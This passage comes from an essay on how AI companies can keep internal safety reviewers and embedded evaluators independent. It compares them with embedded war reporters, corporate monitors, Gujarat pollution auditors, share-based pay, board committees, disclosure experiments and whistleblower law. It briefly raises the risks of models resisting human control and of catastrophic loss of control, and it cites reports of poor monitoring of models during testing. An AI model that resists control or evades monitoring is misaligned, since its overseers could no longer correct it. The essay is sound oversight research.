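When the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, the Pentagon placed more than 600 reporters with military units. They ate, slept and travelled with the troops and depended on them for protection. The rules barred the reporters from revealing some information, such as plans for future operations, but the military did not routinely review their stories before publication.

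Michael Pfau and colleagues compared American newspaper stories from the first days of the invasion of Iraq. Embedded reporters wrote more favourably than other reporters about the military overall and about individual service members. Andrew Lindner later studied more than 700 articles from the first six weeks. He found that embedded reporters concentrated on soldiers' experiences and gave much less attention to Iraqi civilians than reporters who worked independently or from Baghdad.

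The reporters may not have changed their minds about the war. Nobody assigned them to units at random, so those who already admired the military may have been keener to go. Their position also limited what they could report, because someone in an armoured column can't interview a family in a bombed house. An impartial reporter could therefore still write a one-sided story. Similarly, an evaluator inside an AI company meets engineers every day and may never meet anyone harmed by the misuse of a model.

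Embedded journalists also wrote some of the most damaging reports of the war. On 31 March 2003 American soldiers fired on a car at a checkpoint near Najaf and killed several members of a family. Officials said that the soldiers had fired warning shots. William Branigin of the Washington Post, who was with the unit, reported hearing a captain shout at a platoon leader that he had killed a family by not firing a warning shot soon enough. A reporter in Baghdad could not have heard that, and living with the unit didn't stop Branigin from publishing it.

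He was free to print what he had overheard. An Apollo evaluator who heard something similar in a conversation at OpenAI could publish it only if the company confirmed it or she found separate proof. The embedded reporters were probably under more social pressure than AI evaluators will be, since the people they wrote about were keeping them alive, but they were freer to report what people told them.

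### Monitors inside companies

American prosecutors sometimes agree not to prosecute a company if it accepts a monitor, who spends a few years inside the company checking that it has reformed. The monitor is usually a lawyer with a team of investigators. The company pays the monitor, as it would pay an auditor, but the monitor reports to the prosecutors or a court, and the company can't end the arrangement over findings it dislikes.

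Some monitors have stayed critical for a long time. The bank HSBC accepted a monitor in 2012 after admitting serious failures in its controls against money laundering. Michael Cherkasky, a former prosecutor, began the work in 2013. In 2015, when he had been examining HSBC for about a year and a half, the Justice Department told the court that he had found the bank's progress too slow, and that senior managers in part of its American business had resisted critical findings by internal auditors. The public never saw his full report, because an appeals court ruled in 2017 that it should stay sealed.

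Reviewers who answer mainly to the company have sometimes done worse. Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ hired the accounting firm PwC to examine its past transactions and prepare a report for New York's financial regulator. In 2014 the regulator said that PwC had removed a warning and softened the report under pressure from the bank, and PwC agreed to pay $25 million. If the regulator is right, PwC's staff knowingly gave way to a client rather than coming to share its beliefs.

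Two cases can't show how often either outcome happens, and most monitors' reports are confidential, so researchers can't easily check whether monitors become more lenient over time. The comparison still suggests that it matters who can end the relationship. AI evaluators have some of a monitor's access but none of the legal authority behind it. Anthropic and OpenAI invited them voluntarily and could decide not to invite them again. Charnock and colleagues want governments to hear about the most serious unresolved concerns as embedding matures, which would give evaluators a little of that legal authority.

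### Former colleagues and an anchor outside

Some people, like Joe Benton, move from an AI company to a body that evaluates it. That body could still use former employees' inside knowledge by having them advise its team on where to look, while someone without ties to the company decides how serious the findings are.

Many evaluators already share an outlook with company staff, and placing them inside a company can't remove it. But seeing inside several companies may weaken an evaluator's belief that only one of them is responsible, as moving to a rival may for an employee. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Few employees have been able to compare four companies in this way.

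An embedded evaluator's strongest protection may be the colleagues she left behind at her own organisation. Friedkin and Johnsen's rule gives a rough idea of how much they could help. Take the lone reviewer from the earlier example, who starts at 30% among company staff who all say 5%, and let $m$ be the average opinion of the people she listens to. Her estimate settles where

$$x = 0.4\,x + 0.4\,m + 6$$

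If she listens only to company staff, $m$ is 5 and she ends at about 13%, as before. If she gives half of her attention to colleagues at home who still say 30%, $m$ is 17.5 and she ends at about 22%. If she gives those colleagues only a fifth, $m$ is 10 and she ends at about 17%. These figures are also invented, and they depend on her colleagues at home never changing their estimate. They don't show which estimate is right, since the staff may know more.

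Security rules make this protection difficult to keep. To prevent leaks, companies want to limit what evaluators take off the premises, and Charnock and colleagues support measures such as company-owned devices and screening of notes. Apollo Research also has a general policy of sharing sensitive information with as few people as practical. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that an evaluator may be able to discuss the most important evidence only with fellow evaluators on site and the company's own staff, and not with her colleagues back at her own organisation.

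To address this, the company could clear one or two of the evaluator's colleagues to read the same evidence in a secure room, without joining the team or getting to know the staff. They would write down their conclusions before hearing hers. The company would be trusting only one or two more people with its secrets, and the evaluator would have someone outside who could tell her if her judgement had shifted.

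## Do changes to pay, reporting lines and protection for dissent work?

An AI company that wants independent judgement could also change who pays its own reviewers, whom they answer to and what happens when they object. The best evidence that such changes work comes from a field experiment in India, where a reform of this kind cut false pollution readings by about 80%. But many of the auditors had apparently been lying, so it is much less clear that the same reforms would help reviewers who sincerely believe what they say.

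### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many of its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times, measures pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and sends the results to the state regulator. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose their licence. But factories paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, usually less than the cost of taking and testing all the samples, so auditors were probably inventing some of the readings.

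In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They randomly chose about half of the 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions for the new rules and assigned each one an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.

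In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Towards the end, the engineers also repeated readings at factories under the old rules, where the auditors weren't expecting these checks. The table shows how many readings for airborne particles fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. An auditor who wanted to pass a factory without attracting attention would pick a number in that range.

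| | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported 7% of particle readings as above the limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit. The new rules cut these false readings by about 80%.

About six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules than at those in the comparison group, mainly because the worst polluters had cut back. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

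Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Some would probably do little alone. A central fund, for instance, achieves less if the factory can still pick a lenient auditor. The accuracy bonus is easier to assess because it began a year later. Reported pollution had been falling at the factories under the new rules, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus started, with no similar jump at the other factories. Something else could have changed at the same time, so this is weaker evidence than the main result. There is also tentative evidence that the surprise checks helped, since auditors working under the old rules reported more accurately when engineers had recently checked them.

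Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules and reported more honestly at the factories under the new ones, so the reform did more than attract honest firms. This also makes belief drift an unlikely explanation for most of the false readings, because staff who sincerely believed that factories were clean would probably have believed it at every site. Duflo and colleagues present the experiment partly as a test of the argument that auditors can't be impartial while they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. The experiment shows that better incentives can overcome a large bias, but much of that bias seems to have been deliberate.

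The surprise checks would be the easiest part for an AI company to copy. A second team could rerun a random fifth of a red team's tests without saying in advance which ones. That would catch careless work and some effects of drift, such as testers giving up early on an attack because they expect the safeguards to hold. It would help less with the hardest judgements, such as whether a model would ever resist human control, because a second measurement can't settle them as it could for a chimney. A second team from the same company might also share the first team's assumptions and repeat its mistakes.

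### Salaries and shares

The highest and lowest fees in Gujarat differed by about $350 per audit. Safety staff at AI companies have far more at stake, because their employers pay them partly in shares. In September 2026, Nolan reported that Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. A reviewer with a salary of $500,000 and shares worth $4 million would lose $120,000, nearly a quarter of a year's salary, if delaying a model took 3% off the company's value.

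Anthropic says outside evaluators should hold no shares in it, and some people think its safety staff shouldn't either. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined the company in 2025, considered several ways to do this after a critic challenged him about his own shares. A company could pay everyone in cash, or pay only safety staff in cash and keep their total pay the same. It could also pay safety staff less than other researchers, or let them choose to turn down shares. Carlsmith worried that lower pay would lead talented people who care about both safety and money to work on making models more capable instead.

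Cash of equal value avoids that problem at first, but the value is hard to keep equal. If the company gives an engineer $300,000 in shares and a reviewer $300,000 in cash, and the share price then triples, the engineer's shares are worth $900,000. After a few years of this, reviewers may leave or ask to move to a product team. A company could reduce the gap by paying reviewers partly in a broad fund of technology shares, though their pay would still depend partly on how well the industry does.

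The effect of these changes on what reviewers believe is uncertain. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, pay made no significant difference to the advisers' bias. The sums were tiny, so millions of dollars might still have an effect, but the result suggests that a reviewer without shares could still be biased because she belongs to the company. Removing her shares would do more to make her look independent, since outsiders would have one less reason to doubt her.

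Giving shares to charity reduces bias less than it seems to, because the donor still has a reason to want the price to rise. Some Anthropic employees have pledged part of their shares, and one said that the company adds three dollars for every dollar that relatively early staff give, up to half of their shares. On those terms, an employee who pledges $1 million can expect charities to receive $4 million. If the company also gives its part in shares, a 3% fall in the price costs the charities $120,000. Her reason for wanting those shares to rise is now generous rather than selfish, which may make it easier to act on with a clear conscience. Another employee, who had pledged half of his shares, accepted that pledged money is still a source of bias. He argued that his own shares added very little to it, because he would want his colleagues' much larger donations to succeed anyway.

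Another option is to defer the reward. After the financial crisis, European regulators made banks hold back part of senior staff's bonuses for several years, so that the bank could cancel the payments if the business turned out badly. An AI company could similarly wait some years after a reviewer approved each model before releasing her shares. This would give her a reason to care about harms that emerge slowly, but little extra reason to worry about the worst ones, because a catastrophe would make the shares worthless whenever she was due to receive them. Deferral also makes it more expensive to resign in protest.

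In 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise not to criticise the company. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign, though he thought it would cost him most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares and released former staff from the promise. A company that wants its reviewers to speak freely should give up the power to cancel their pay for criticising it.

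In the discussion of Carlsmith's move, someone also suggested letting internal critics keep their shares, because a critic is more persuasive inside a company when she can tell colleagues that her proposal will cost her money too. Outsiders would find her more credible if she held no shares, because they find it hard to tell which statements serve the company. The argument is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it. A company could act on both points by letting researchers who argue for safer designs hold shares, while paying only cash to the few people who judge whether a model is safe to release.

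### Who safety staff answer to

Safety staff at OpenAI and Anthropic ultimately answer to a chief executive who is also responsible for selling products. A common proposal is for a committee of directors to appoint the head of risk assessment, set her pay and approve any dismissal. Many listed companies do roughly this for their head of internal audit. The study of American banks gives the idea some support, since banks whose risk officers had more authority lost less in the financial crisis.

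OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has some of the necessary powers. When the company created it in May 2024, Sam Altman was a member and it could only make recommendations. Fortune (2024) reports that it became independent of management that September and gained authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches. Its members at the time were Zico Kolter, Quora's chief executive Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026.

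The committee's role became more formal in October 2025, when OpenAI changed its corporate structure. In agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the company promised to put safety and security decisions ahead of financial considerations. O'Brien reports that Kolter sits on the non-profit parent's board but not on the board of the business. He may, however, attend all of the business board's meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small AI policy group, was cautiously optimistic, especially if the committee could hire its own staff, but warned that the commitments might have little effect in practice.

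In 2025, Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever held back a model. OpenAI later said it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns raised by its researchers, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety* (2026). This is good evidence that the staff had influence, but it doesn't show that the committee used its powers.

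The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hold no shares in the company and choose their own successors. They have included Neil Buddy Shah, who has run the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine, who leads a think tank on national security. Christiano was one of the first trustees. The Trust itself owns a special class of shares that lets it elect directors, eventually a majority of them. The clearest public uses of its powers are its appointments of the technology executives Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings in 2025. If the Trust disagreed with management about a model, its strongest response would be to change the board, which is slow compared with a launch schedule. A large enough majority of the other shareholders can also change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

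Reporting directly to the board doesn't always make reviewers more candid. In 2010 Carolyn Strand Norman, Anna Rose and Jacob Rose published an experiment in which experienced internal auditors assessed the risk of fraud. Those who reported to the directors' audit committee felt more personally threatened by giving bad news than those who reported to management, and assessed the risk as lower. They may have feared that directors would overreact, or that managers would punish them for bypassing management. An AI company that changed its reporting lines would therefore need to protect reviewers from both directors and managers.

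Reporting lines affect who hears a reviewer's opinion more than they affect the opinion itself. If the staff have sincerely come to think that a model is safe, the committee will get the same reassuring advice the chief executive would have got. The committee would need a few experts of its own to notice the problem by rerunning tests and reading the raw results, as the engineers in Gujarat did for the regulator.

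Directors can drift as well, but Christiano has made that easier to detect in his own case. On joining the committee, Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. If a year passes without such a catastrophe and he learns nothing new, his estimate for the remaining two years should be

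$$1 - \frac{1 - 0.15}{1 - 0.04} \approx 11\%$$

If Christiano instead said 3%, he would need to explain what evidence had reassured him, and people outside OpenAI could judge that evidence for themselves. He warns that his figures are subjective and not stable, so a small change would mean nothing. Still, few internal reviewers have left such a clear record of what they believed when they started.

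### When having to explain oneself helps

A new reporting line also changes whom a reviewer has to convince. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a research review by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, found that expecting to justify their judgements makes people more self-critical only under fairly narrow conditions. As in the experiments Kunda reviewed, people must learn in advance that they will have to explain themselves. They must also not know what the audience wants to hear, or they tend to shift towards it. The audience should be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be more interested in how people reached a judgement than in how things turned out.

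People who have already committed to a decision tend to look for ways to defend it. Accountability helps mainly with errors that come from careless or one-sided thinking. It can't supply a method that nobody has, such as a reliable test of a model's intentions.

A reviewer who answers to the head of a product knows that he wants to release it, and she may play down the danger to please him. If she answers to someone who is worried, such as Christiano, she may exaggerate the danger to please him. A company could avoid both problems by having each assessment read by an expert picked at random from a panel with different views. It would tell the reviewer about this before testing began, but not name the expert until she had finished. The expert would then ask which evidence she had found hardest to explain and what would have changed her mind. Judging her by whether a catastrophe followed would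 work badly, because catastrophes are rare even after reckless approvals.

### Declaring a conflict of interest

Companies often disclose conflicts of interest because disclosing them is much cheaper than removing them. But disclosure can make advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore showed this in a 2005 experiment in which people guessed the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had a closer look suggested a value to them. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average, and those who earned more when it was high suggested about $20. When the guessers knew about this second incentive, the advisers suggested about $24.

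The guessers discounted the advice when they knew about the conflict, but by too little, and ended up worse off than people who had not known. Cain and colleagues thought disclosure made advisers feel morally free to exaggerate, because they had given fair warning. Advisers may also have raised their figures because they expected people to discount them. The guessers found it hard to ignore a specific number once they had heard it, even from someone they had reason to distrust.

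Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, tested whether the threat of a penalty would help. They paired 202 students as advisers and investors. The investor had to predict a hidden number between 1 and 100. The adviser knew that it lay between 26 and 50, so the honest advice was 38, but the adviser earned more when the investor predicted a higher number. In some sessions the investor knew about this incentive, and in some the investor could also choose in advance to pay 10 points, if the investment lost money, to have the adviser fined 25 points for bad advice.

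When investors did not know about the incentive, the advice was 20 away from 38 on average, whether or not a fine was possible. With disclosure alone the advice was 15 away, and with disclosure and the threat of a fine it was 10 away. Only the combination was clearly better than the other arrangements. Disclosure alone did not make the advice worse this time, perhaps because investors could refuse to invest, which would cost the adviser the bonus. When there were no fines, 22% of investors who knew about the incentive refused, and none of those who did not know about it did.

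The fine worked better than the points at stake would suggest. An adviser who talked an investor up from 38 to 100 would gain 40% of the difference, or about 25 points, the same amount as the fine. But only 15% of investors who knew about the incentive chose to punish bad advice, so an adviser's expected loss was less than 4 points. Most advisers couldn't have known how rarely investors would punish them, and may have expected investors to be angrier than they were.

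This suggests that an AI company needs to do more than state in a risk report that the authors own shares. Readers can't tell from that how far to adjust the conclusions, and the authors might feel that they have dealt with the problem. A penalty might help against knowing exaggeration, but someone has to establish that the advice was bad. Church and Kuang could do so because they knew the hidden number, whereas a company may never learn whether an approval was reckless or unlucky. A penalty also can't deter a reviewer from an error she doesn't know she is making, though it might lead her to check her work more carefully.

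### Appointed critics and real ones

If everyone on a review team has come to agree, a manager could ask one member to argue against the release. In two studies published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared such devil's advocates with people who really disagreed. In one study, real dissenters led others to think of more and better solutions than devil's advocates did, even when the group knew that the devil's advocate believed what she had been told to argue. In the other, hearing a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

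People may take a real dissenter more seriously than a devil's advocate because she shows courage and could change their minds. They can treat a devil's advocate as part of the procedure, and feel that they have considered the other side when they were never likely to be persuaded. These were short experiments with people who had little at stake, so the results don't prove that appointed critics are useless to a safety team, and a devil's advocate can still find real flaws in a test.

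Arguing against a release may also affect the reviewer assigned to do it more than it affects her colleagues. Debaters came to believe the side they were randomly assigned, and students who wrote down the weaknesses in their own case became less biased. A reviewer in this role might therefore recover some of her old doubts, even if she convinces nobody else. The company could rotate the role so that everyone takes a turn, and ask for the argument in writing before the team discusses the model. It would still need some real dissenters, so it would have to hire people who disagree with it and avoid driving them out.

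### Legal protection for speaking up

California has the most specific law. SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job at a leading AI developer is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which includes many internal reviewers. A company may not punish them for reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

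If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous channel for reports, tell the employee every month what they are doing about her report, and pass reports to directors and senior officers at least once a quarter. An executive accused of wrongdoing doesn't receive the reports about himself.

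The European Union's general whistleblowing rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They protect a wider group than SB 53 does, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. They also protect people who go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. The European Commission's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting channel since late 2025. It is less clear how much the rules and the channel would help someone who works in San Francisco or who sees a danger that doesn't break the Act.

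The United States has no equivalent federal law written for AI. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with support from both parties. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report serious dangers or security weaknesses, even those that break no law. It would also stop companies from making staff sign away these rights.

SB 53 does not list outside safety groups among those an employee may safely tell. This matters because OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers involved their contact with such groups. OpenAI says it dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October, asking him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. To protect such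 contact by law, lawmakers would have to decide which outside groups an employee may talk to and what she may tell them, because a company has good reasons to keep dangerous technical details secret.

The same letter describes a failure that protection from dismissal would not have prevented. Citing the New York Times, it says that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Constantin reports that, according to the letter, the executives replied that tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If this account is right, the two employees kept their own judgement, recognised a serious weakness and reported it, but their managers overruled them. SB 53's quarterly reports to directors might help in such a case, if the employees used the formal channel.

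Whistleblower laws address self-censorship and retaliation but not belief drift, because a reviewer who has come to think a model is safe has nothing to report. The laws may still slow drift indirectly by keeping worried people in their jobs. If Friedkin and Johnsen's model of social influence is roughly right, a law that protects one stubborn critic could help several of her colleagues keep their doubts, even if she never files a report.
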